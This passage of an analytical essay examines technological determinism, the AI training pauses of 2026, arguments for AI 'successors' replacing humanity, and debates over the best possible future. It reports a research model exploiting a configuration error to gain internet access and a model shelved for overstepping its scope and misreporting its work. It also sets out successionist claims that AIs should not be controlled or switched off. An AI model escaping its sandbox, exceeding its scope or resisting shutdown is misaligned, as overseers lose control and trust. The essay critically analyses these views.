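Drago acknowledges that steering technology is hard, and refers readers to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who proposed in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military competition can force societies onto a particular path. A society that rejects a useful technology may lose markets or wars to one that adopts it, so the survivors are those that adopted it in time. Dafoe also argued that determinism can be right on a large scale while human choices explain the details. For example, competition might ensure that every great power has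 railways without determining where the stations are.

Japan's experience with guns fits this account. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and by 1600 guns were decisive in battles there. According to *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, the Japanese then centralised production and had banished the gun by 1668. They could do without it for about two centuries because they were closed to outside influence and fought only among themselves. Kings in France and England, which had armed rivals nearby, also tried to restrict guns but could not enforce their edicts.

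*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize that accepts much of its determinism, gives the example of the Amish, who still reject much modern technology. In feudal times a stronger society would have conquered them, but now a government protects them. Laws and treaties can therefore weaken the pressure to adopt a technology. Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. Coordination may improve, although an agreement that takes 50 years to reach would be useless if full automation takes 15.

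In his technological completion conjecture, Bostrom suggests that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The main condition, which he states explicitly, is that scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease. The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices, so it allows for considerable path dependence. For example, instant long-distance communication is a basic capability, and Bell's telephone is one way to provide it.

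However, people can have a capability without using it, just as countries can have nuclear weapons for decades without dropping them. If Bostrom is right, people who keep developing technology will one day be able to automate all work, but they could still reserve some of it for themselves. The conjecture also doesn't specify when this would happen. A lasting ban on one important technology, while research continued on everything else, would be a counterexample, but Mechanize and its critics disagree about whether such a ban could last.

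Kelly makes the broader claim that all technology, considered as a single system he calls the "technium", evolves in directions of its own. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable but the details of its design were not. Like Barnett and colleagues, he relies on simultaneous inventions and on parallels between ancient societies. He also cites a simulation by Arthur in which simple logic circuits combine at random into more complex ones, and the same stable patterns appear in run after run.

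Arthur's work therefore supports both sides. Some combinations may work so well that inventors keep finding them, while other choices depend on who made them first. Kelly himself gives an example of the second kind. The United States had set its standards for electrical voltage and frequency by 1900 and has not changed them since. European countries chose different standards, and electric lights work just as well there.

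Kelly lists 13 qualities that technology tends to increase, including efficiency, complexity, diversity, freedom and beauty. Nye objects in American Scientist that these can conflict, since a more complex machine may be less efficient. As with the courier's time and money, someone has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another, so the list does not define a best state. Nye also asks why a benign technium would have produced poisons, computer viruses and weapons of mass destruction. Kelly's account also does not lead to a final state. He describes new technologies piling up on old ones that rarely disappear, and notes that people still buy more bicycles than cars each year.

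### The pauses of 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 tested part of the Mechanize forecast. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reported in August that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks because of security risks. OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after the company tightened its security.

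OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later.

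On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage that gives a model its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei still considers a halt to AI progress "infeasible and undesirable". *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

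These events show that companies can delay AI even while competing fiercely. The pauses do not refute Barnett and colleagues, who already accept that delay is possible, and they hardly confirm the forecast, because none of these companies tried to give up the technology for good. We would expect the same short pauses whether or not people could one day renounce full automation.

The pauses do show how competition limits delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead could delay twice by six weeks without falling behind, but not three times, unless its rivals slowed down as well. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's September pause put it at a competitive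 disadvantage, and that the company wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose out to faster ones.

Renouncing full automation for good would probably require a rule binding every serious competitor. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes an American bill that would permanently ban AI far more intelligent than humans. Even such a ban might not prevent full automation, since a machine can replace a worker without being superintelligent. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

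The same article describes a proposal to spend perhaps ten years making chips that can only run existing models, instead of chips that can train new frontier models. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so this rule could be easier to enforce than Britain's ban on exporting machinery. But it would still be a delay, and a harder test would come after the ten years, when governments had to decide whether to keep doing without a technology they knew how to build.

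### Is it worth hurrying?

Even if full automation is inevitable, it does not follow that it should come sooner. Barnett and colleagues argue for speed by appealing to its benefits, which include material abundance, longer lives for billions of people and perhaps an end to chronic pain. This appeal supplies the value premise needed to answer Hume's objection. It is also a serious reason to hurry, because if a cure would save a million lives a year, each year of delay would mean a million preventable deaths. But they devote only two short paragraphs to the benefits, and claim that these far outweigh the drawbacks without estimating either.

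*Water Above the Ocean* accepts that delay causes deaths, but points out that faster change leaves people less time to prepare. It adds that two routes to the same end can have very different consequences. For example, Britain was probably going to lose its empire whatever anyone did. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

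In an earlier article, which Drago quotes, Barnett himself put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live well on investments, charity or government payments, and Mechanize expects governments to share the wealth widely because they already redistribute so much income. Drago replies that governments now have a reason to invest in their citizens because they need those citizens' work. Many states funded by oil do not need their people's work, and their people often suffer. Full automation would put most governments in a similar position, and the faster it came, the less time citizens would have to secure a share of the wealth while their work still gave them bargaining power.

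## The moral case for AI successors

Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation because of what it could do for people, but successionists think humanity should gladly hand the world over to more capable minds, even if humans then die out.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view its most familiar image, AI as humanity's children, in the title of his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him as saying that he was less alarmed than many because he considered future machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form".

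Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines through rewards), sees AI succeeding humans as part of the history of the universe. In 2023, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the universe has had four great stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed beings. He said that parents can make a child without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understand it can change it in new ways and at new speeds. He thinks we should be proud of starting the stage of designed beings.

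Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025, which staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further.

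These three might not accept the same successor. If a machine outthought everyone alive but experienced nothing, Moravec could still call it our child, since people built it, and it would be the kind of designed intelligence Sutton celebrates. For Faggella, it would be a torch with no flame, because it would lack consciousness. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, calls humanity a stepping stone and says we should step aside if the machines are conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander asks for more than consciousness. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were distinct individuals and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity.

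### Does species matter?

Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called it "speciesist" to put human minds ahead of digital ones. The argument is that species has no moral weight in itself, and that whatever does have moral weight, such as consciousness, could exist in a computer as well as in a brain. If so, wanting humans to inherit the future merely because they are human would be a prejudice.

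The first premise is plausible. If a visitor from another planet could feel pain, it would be wrong to torture her, whatever her biology. But the two premises support equality, not replacement. If a digital mind matters exactly as much as a human, killing a human to make room for it is as bad as killing one human to make room for another.

To get from equality to replacement, successionists must also claim that more capable minds matter more. Faggella seems to accept this, since Kulveit quotes him describing a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents". But we don't think a brilliant surgeon's life matters more than her patient's. Opponents of speciesism usually argue that animals' suffering counts even though animals reason less well than we do, so they can hardly rank minds by intelligence. Faggella could reply that humans matter more than mice because human lives contain richer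 experiences, and that an AI's might be richer still. This is a better argument, but it bases worth on experience, and a machine can be very capable without experiencing anything.

Sutton also objects to controlling AIs. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether parents would want a button that turned their child off, as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. If AIs are conscious, this is a serious objection to some ways of making them safe. But it supports only letting AIs live freely alongside humans, not letting them displace humans.

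### Would successors make a better world?

The second argument is about how much good the future contains. Its premises are roughly these.

1. The more value the world contains, the better, no matter who enjoys it.
2. Advanced AIs could realise far more value than humans can.
3. They could do so only, or at least best, if they replaced us.
4. The AIs that people actually build will be of this kind.

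The first premise, taken strictly, implies that we should fill the universe with the most valuable experiences possible. The second may well be true, since machines could in principle last longer, travel further and feel things that we can't.

The third premise is doubtful. Humans occupy one small planet, and successors could have nearly everything else. In Faggella's own image, lighting a second torch does not require putting out the first. A participant in the discussion of *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* adds that successors might need humans. If the successors' values contained a mistake, correcting it could require acting against their wishes, which humans could do only if they were still in control.

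The fourth premise is the riskiest. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a superb optimiser could fill the galaxy with paperclips. It might not be conscious either. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, which would make conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. That theory is disputed, but talking to a machine won't settle whether it is conscious. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the philosopher Susan Schneider explained how a fluent chatbot can convincingly act conscious without being conscious. Alexander points out that even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, but need not care about art or music.

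Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but then rely on the much stronger claim that the successors we are likely to get if nobody intervenes will be good.

A successionist could reply that the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk. Suppose a future with humans in charge is worth 1, one with valuable successors is worth 100, and one with worthless successors is worth 0. If the chance of valuable successors is 20 per cent, handing over now has an expected value of 20, so a strict maximiser would prefer it to keeping humans in charge for ever. But if people first find out which kind of successor they have built, and hand over only to the valuable kind, the expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1, or 20.8. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay loses more than about 4 per cent of the future's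 value. If the future lasts a billion years, a century's delay takes up only a ten-millionth of it. Even someone who cares only about total value has a reason to wait, provided that people can eventually learn which kind they have built and that civilisation survives in the meantime.

Forethought, a research group, defends the milder proposal of handing important decisions to AIs that are willing to revise their values after careful moral reflection. It expects such AIs to decide much better than we would, and argues that making something close to today's values permanent would probably lose almost all possible value. Humans could live on under this arrangement. But the proposal still depends on building AIs that reflect well, and people would have to judge whether they had built such AIs before giving up the power to correct a failure.

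### If it is coming anyway

Sutton gave Patel four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable: no government or organisation can impose one view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed us.

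The first and last steps are open to question. Countries can agree to ban one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. They did this with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although cheap substitutes made that ban easier. Among humans, power also doesn't reliably go to the most intelligent, though the gap between humans and a superintelligence might matter far more than the gaps between humans.

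Patel accepted all four steps but rejected the attitude Sutton recommends. He said we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though they would be human like us. A Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton had already agreed that succession could turn out well or badly, so its inevitability is no reason to welcome whichever version arrives.

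In the abstract of his lecture *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" we should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. This argument needs the further premise that we should embrace whatever is inevitable, so Hume's objection applies here as it did to Land's will to think.

Sutton also has a reply that doesn't depend on inevitability. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, because people want different futures and will fight over them. He would rather they worked on their own lives and families. This is a good argument against planning the next million years in detail, but it also counts against building a successor to humanity, which would impose one group's plan on everyone else.

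### Loyalty, the living and consent

Many people would object to replacement even if the successors were conscious, kind and happier than we are. The philosopher Bernard Williams is the best-known defender of loyalty to humanity. The strongest form of this loyalty doesn't require believing that humans are the most important beings in the universe. A father can save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child without thinking she is the better child. Vox's reporter asks who the supposedly more valuable successors would be "more valuable to". She argues that things are always valuable to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves.

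Successionists can answer that a racist might say the same about his race. The answer has some force, because people have often used loyalty to excuse cruelty. But loyalty can have limits. The father may save his daughter first, but he may not steal another child's kidney for her. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to die out, but not abusing conscious machines.

It is harder to say what the loyalty is to, because Homo sapiens has always been changing, as Vox acknowledges, and our descendants in a million years may resemble us no more than we resemble our distant ancestors. *Why I am not a successionist* still favours a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if it came more slowly and contained less total value. The essay acknowledges the objection that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans seems to have no reason to reject a faster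 simulation of the same process. One possible answer is that humans are the apes' actual descendants, and that ancestry matters to us in a way that speed does not, though Moravec would say that machines are our descendants too.

The roughly eight billion people now alive have a more direct claim, because killing them would take away their projects, friends and children, while a digital mind that nobody creates loses nothing. Someone who counts only total value will reject this distinction and say that future minds will be as real as we are once they exist. A more cautious successionist can accept the distinction and propose that nobody die early. Humanity could end without anyone being killed if people freely chose to have fewer children while machines gradually took over.

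Kulveit thinks most people want their children to inherit the future, so AI succession would in practice require force or trickery. A majority vote wouldn't make it consensual, because people can agree to give up their own lives or hopes of grandchildren, but not other people's. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which is a demanding condition for the view that people shouldn't resist succession.

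He also pointed out that most people have never had much influence over nation states or nuclear weapons. That is true, but they can still object when someone launches a nuclear weapon.

In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, one defender of AI succession compares humanity to a forest. He would not replace every forest on Earth with a better one, because variety has value, but he would happily replace many of the poorer ones. The comparison leaves out consent, which a forest cannot give or refuse. Kulveit would rather postpone the choice. He thinks that individuals and societies could become much wiser, and that a wiser humanity could still decide to hand over to AI.

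### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly asks why people come to believe in succession, whether or not they are right. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly tries to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it perceives. Conflicts between a person's beliefs cause a similar discomfort, and ideas that relieve it tend to spread.

An engineer may believe that machines much cleverer than us could escape our control, that she is helping to build them, and that she is a good person. She can relieve the tension between these beliefs by deciding that the risk is small, that someone worse would build the machines if she didn't, or that losing control would be good, which makes her a hero in her own eyes. Kulveit adds other pressures towards this last view, including grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and the habit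 of equating technology with progress. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development. He also suggests that chatbots may help to spread the view, because those that persuade users they are conscious can gain attention and protection.

This account does not show that successionism is false, because a belief that people hold for comfort can still be true. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately in an appendix. Some of his allies hold comforting beliefs too. People who dread obsolescence have a motive for insisting that no machine could ever be conscious, and Kulveit himself calls flat denials of AI's moral standing unsound.

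If AI researchers would find succession attractive whether or not it was good, their support is weak evidence that it is good, and we have to judge their reasons instead. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people support succession, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

Kulveit offers no survey to support his explanation, though researchers could test it. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among outsiders who know the same arguments. This difference would not be conclusive, because people who already like the idea may be more likely to take such jobs. A better test would track people's views from before they joined an AI company until several years afterwards.

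## Whether society would settle on the best possible future

The case for AI successors rests partly on how much value they could create, and some people think value has a best possible form. One proposed form is utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much wellbeing as possible per unit, just as Kurzweil's computronium is matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in 2012 for resources arranged to produce the most pleasure. Some writers use the two words interchangeably, while others use "utilitronium" for whatever they regard as the ultimate good, such as satisfied preferences.

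Nobody knows what the best arrangement of matter would look like. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that it might be the size of a planet, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation that found the design would copy it throughout the universe, and any other use of matter would be a waste.

### What utilitronium assumes

Utilitronium is best only if wellbeing alone is good in itself. The case for hedonium depends on ethical hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines as the view that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Someone who also values knowledge or friendship would see a universe of hedonium as almost empty of value.

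Pleasures must also fit on one scale, or no design could count as producing the most pleasure. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* admits that we have conflicting intuitions about this, but argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary.

Copies must also keep their full value. Suppose the first blissful cube is worth 1, but each identical copy is worth half as much as the one before because it adds no variety. Infinitely many cubes are then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. A civilisation that stopped at ten cubes would lose less than 0.1 per cent of the possible value.

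Some views in population ethics also count a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds a critical level. If that level is 10 and a cube's brief life contains 2 units of wellbeing, each new cube makes the world worse by 8, even if its life is blissful throughout.

A total utilitarian, who ranks futures by adding up everyone's wellbeing, can accept all these assumptions and still have a practical reason for caution. A civilisation that can make hedonium can presumably make its opposite too. Shulman argued that the best hardware could produce as much pleasure as pain from the same energy. Knutsson replies that hardware for pain might still be easier to build or take fewer resources.

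### Why a good future may be far from the best

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many possible futures come close to the best one, without assuming that utilitronium is the goal. They define a "best feasible future" as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, so it need not be perfect. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent.

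They measure value with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, with extinction worth 0 and a best feasible future worth 1. A future therefore falls short of mostly great only if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people with no war, a restored natural world and hardly any animal suffering. They conclude that even this future could miss most of the value within reach. That is hard to accept at first, because most people offered such a future would refuse the coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this intuition but maintain their conclusion.

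Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or did something else that now seems monstrous, and often even the victims didn't recognise it as wrong. On many moral views, the present also contains a catastrophe, such as the misery of tens of billions of factory-farmed animals a year or the more than 70 million abortions a year.

Wealth would not automatically prevent such mistakes. A rich society might treat conscious digital minds as property, which could be a grave wrong. If it gave them votes instead, they might soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that is acceptable on most reasonable moral views.

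One flaw can do so much damage if goods are multiplied together. Suppose a future's value is the product of its scores for happiness, freedom, variety, justice and scale, each between 0 and 1. If every score is 0.8, the value is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent of the best possible. If value were the average of the scores, it would be 80 per cent. Under multiplication, a future must score about 0.87 on every factor to be mostly great, and about 0.98 to be near-best.

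Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures* gives results for a case in which five factors vary independently and each is equally likely to take any score from 0 to 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03, and only one in a thousand exceeds 0.48.

The share of futures worth more than 0.5 depends heavily on whether the five factors are independent. They may not be, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also make good decisions about suffering and population. If all five factors always had the same score, that share would be about 13 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when they are independent.

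*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two negatives multiply to a positive, so a world that is both miserable and unjust could count as good.

Life in a future that scores low could still be good. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our world, even with all harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

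### Which moral views escape

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it ranks many futures close to the best, and "fussy" if it doesn't. Total utilitarianism is fussy because, on this view, twice as many resources can produce twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To get close to the best future, people would also have to use nearly all those galaxies in almost exactly the right way, since the best experiences may be far better than ordinary good ones.

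Linear views imply that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. This implication is strange, which is one reason to think that value has a ceiling.

A view that puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe is still linear in practice if the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and a very short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. To be easygoing, a view must put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, and the ceiling must be low enough for us to approach.

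Even then, the result depends on how the view combines goods and bads. Suppose that *n* units of good are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows, and that bads subtract value on the same curve. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while another has 5 units of good and no bad. If we apply the curve to goods and bads separately, the first future is worth 0.999 − 0.5, or 0.499, and the second is worth 0.969. If we subtract the bads before applying the curve, the first future has 9 net units and is worth 0.998, which is more than the second.

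If a view counts goods and bads separately, even small amounts of bad rule out a mostly-great future. In a natural version of such a view, using one part in 10²² of the universe's resources for bad ends would be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view is clearly easygoing only if it puts a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes and subtracts bads from goods before applying that ceiling.

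They find this view implausible because it implies that a million galaxies of misery could cancel a million galaxies of happiness, and that adding one small utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great. This is a serious objection, but the linear view faces one too, because it implies that risking a utopia at odds of 100,000 to 1 can be justified. Someone who finds that gamble harder to accept can reasonably keep the easygoing view.

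### Would people agree after more thought?

People may still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether most people would come to recognise the best future and want to bring it about. Even if all advanced societies develop the same technology, as Barnett and colleagues expect, they could still use it for different ends.

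Nearly everyone already values health and wealth, but mainly because these help with almost any goal. A hedonist and someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want can both support curing a disease. If they could redesign minds, the hedonist might choose endless bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, and the two would disagree. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

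Past moral progress is also weak evidence that society would settle on the best possible future. We judge history by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, but animals such as chickens can't protest, and neither can people who will never exist. Designers could also make digital servants that never object to their work.

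AI advisers might correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people wouldn't have to follow their advice. A man who suspects that endless reflection would leave him caring no more about his wife than about a stranger might still buy her a birthday present. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had met their own needs, but billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at that rate, and they give away about $50 billion.

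Forethought's main argument concerns what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, careful people might all discover them, but the facts could seem so alien that few would act on them. If instead the best future for each person is the one they would want after ideal reflection, people have more reason to care about the answer but will probably reach different ones. Even two committed utilitarians would need to agree on what pleasure is and which of countless possible experiences produces the most of it.

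The argument about ideal reflection depends on few futures being nearly as good as the best one. If many were, two people could disagree about which experiences are best and still be happy with each other's choice.

### What trade could achieve

People who never agree might still get most of what they want by trading. Suppose two groups each own half of the reachable universe. One wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and cares little about anywhere else, while the other wants as much utilitronium as possible. If the utopians keep the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

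Trade helps less when both groups want the whole universe. If one values only bliss and the other only wisdom, each can achieve 50 per cent of its best future with its half. They would do better by filling the universe with minds that are both blissful and wise. If such minds produced 90 per cent as much of each good as minds built for that good alone, both groups would get 90 per cent. But there may be no similar compromise for worshippers of two gods who each demand exclusive devotion. Ten equally powerful groups of that kind would get 10 per cent each.

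Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. If a unit of misery counts 100 times as much as a unit of happiness, using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would outweigh the good in the other 99 per cent. Trade could also fail if a few people seize all the power, since nobody with the right values may then have anything to trade, or if a majority bans whatever a minority values most.

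Forethought nevertheless considers trade more promising than general agreement. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements about something nobody can measure.

### What idealised wishes would decide

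In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should look for agreement in people's idealised wishes, not their present ones. The AI would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would choose B if he knew this, so giving him A wouldn't help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve. He wishes he were free of hatred, and without it he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would not count the murder among Fred's idealised wishes.

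The AI would act where many people's idealised wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make a particular thing happen. Where people's wishes diverged because they had not yet made some important decision, it would leave the options open. If the wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to work out, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely.

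This caution limits how far the AI could optimise the future. If idealised people agreed only that torture should end, the AI would be authorised to do little more than end torture. Forethought's doubts about reflection apply here too, because the designers must decide how to resolve contradictions and how far to take people from their present views, and each choice could change the outcome. Yudkowsky himself raised the possibility that different starting definitions would lead to different stable results, a form of path dependence.

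He also thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. His AI was meant to let humanity choose what came next, including a replacement for the AI itself. Before he finished the essay, he had second thoughts about the rules on agreement, because he worried that if people had to compromise at every step, they might never manage to replace a poor first design.

### Berlin's objection to a perfect whole

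The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that no society could have all good things together, because genuine goods conflict even when resources are plentiful. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. If liberty, protection, justice and mercy are all real goods, no society can have all of them in full, however advanced its technology. Berlin also thought that believing in a perfect society was dangerous, because people who think perfection is within reach may accept almost any sacrifice to achieve it.

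One reply is that we can still rank combinations of conflicting goods. The courier could not have both the shortest time and the lowest cost, but once he put a price on his time, one route was best. Similarly, a judge might find the best balance between justice and mercy even if she has to give up some of each. Berlin's conflicts don't by themselves rule out a best possible future, though they do rule out one that contains every good in full.

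To rule that out, a pluralist must add that some combinations have no correct ranking. Suppose we score three futures for liberty and equality. F scores 9 and 4, G scores 6 and 7, and H scores 5 and 6. G is better than H on both counts, so H cannot be the best. But if no fact determines how much equality a unit of liberty is worth, neither F nor G is better than the other. They needn't be equally good either, since there may be a gap between them like the one Thornley described between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

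Moorhouse and MacAskill rule out such gaps by assuming that, of any two futures, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Forethought calls this "a very substantive assumption". Without it, "90 per cent of the best" may have no clear meaning. Society could still make a serious mistake by choosing H, but neither F nor G would be the one future it ought to reach.

The reply that different values can be ranked is most convincing for small trade-offs. Drivers who accept a speed limit give up a little liberty for a lot of safety, and few of them find the two impossible to compare. The reply is less convincing for whole ways of life, such as life in a monastery and life in a carnival, unless someone can explain what a common scale would measure.

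### When a measure replaces the goal

Even if everyone agreed on the best future, they would need some way to measure progress towards it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track when people pursue it hard. For example, exam results may be a good measure of how well a school teaches until the school cuts everything that isn't on the exam.

Suppose a society's value is *a* times *b*, and it has 100 units of effort to divide between them. Officials can measure *a* but not *b*.

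| Effort on *a* | Effort on *b* | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, raising *a* also raises the value, so *a* seems to be a good measure. After 50, each extra unit lowers it. An official who maximises *a* alone ends with a value of zero, whereas an even split yields 2,500. A less determined official who stopped at 60 would still have 2,400.

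Phil Tinline argues in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* that optimisation favours what people can measure over what they can't. Social media companies, for instance, maximise attention and so reward vivid displays of feeling over thought. Tinline suggests using constraints more. In the example, requiring *b* to be at least 40 would keep the value at 2,400, or 96 per cent of the best, while a minimum of 10 would let it fall to 900. Officials therefore need at least a rough idea of how much *b* matters, even if they can't measure it.

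The same problem could affect hedonium. If *a* is pleasure and *b* is everything else that makes a life worth living, a universe of hedonium corresponds to the last row of the table. If hedonists are right that only pleasure matters, there is no *b* and hedonium is best. Maximising *a* times *b* gives 2,500, so Goodhart's law is not an objection to maximising the right objective. But it is a good reason not to push one measure to its limit while we are unsure what it leaves out.

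MacAskill also advises against committing to one picture of the best future. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks people should work towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself to a near-best future. People could also misjudge what makes a good viatopia, but they would have a chance to correct it if they had not already committed most of the universe's resources.

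## The charge that these arguments are prophecy

Tipler, Kurzweil, Land and the founders of Mechanize disagree about where technology is heading, but each claims to know. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can know this. His main targets were Marxists and fascists, but he used "historicism" for any attempt to predict the course of history from the laws or trends behind it.

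### Trends and laws

A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a pattern in what has happened in some place over some period. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and Popper pointed out that a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. South Korea's population, for example, grew for decades and then began to fall around 2020. Popper thought historicists lacked imagination because they could not picture a change in the conditions behind their favourite trend.

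He also held that scientific predictions are conditional, for example that a sealed can will burst if you heat it enough. In a 1948 lecture, Popper explained that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without any "if" because the solar system is almost isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. Human societies don't repeat themselves, partly because people keep inventing things.

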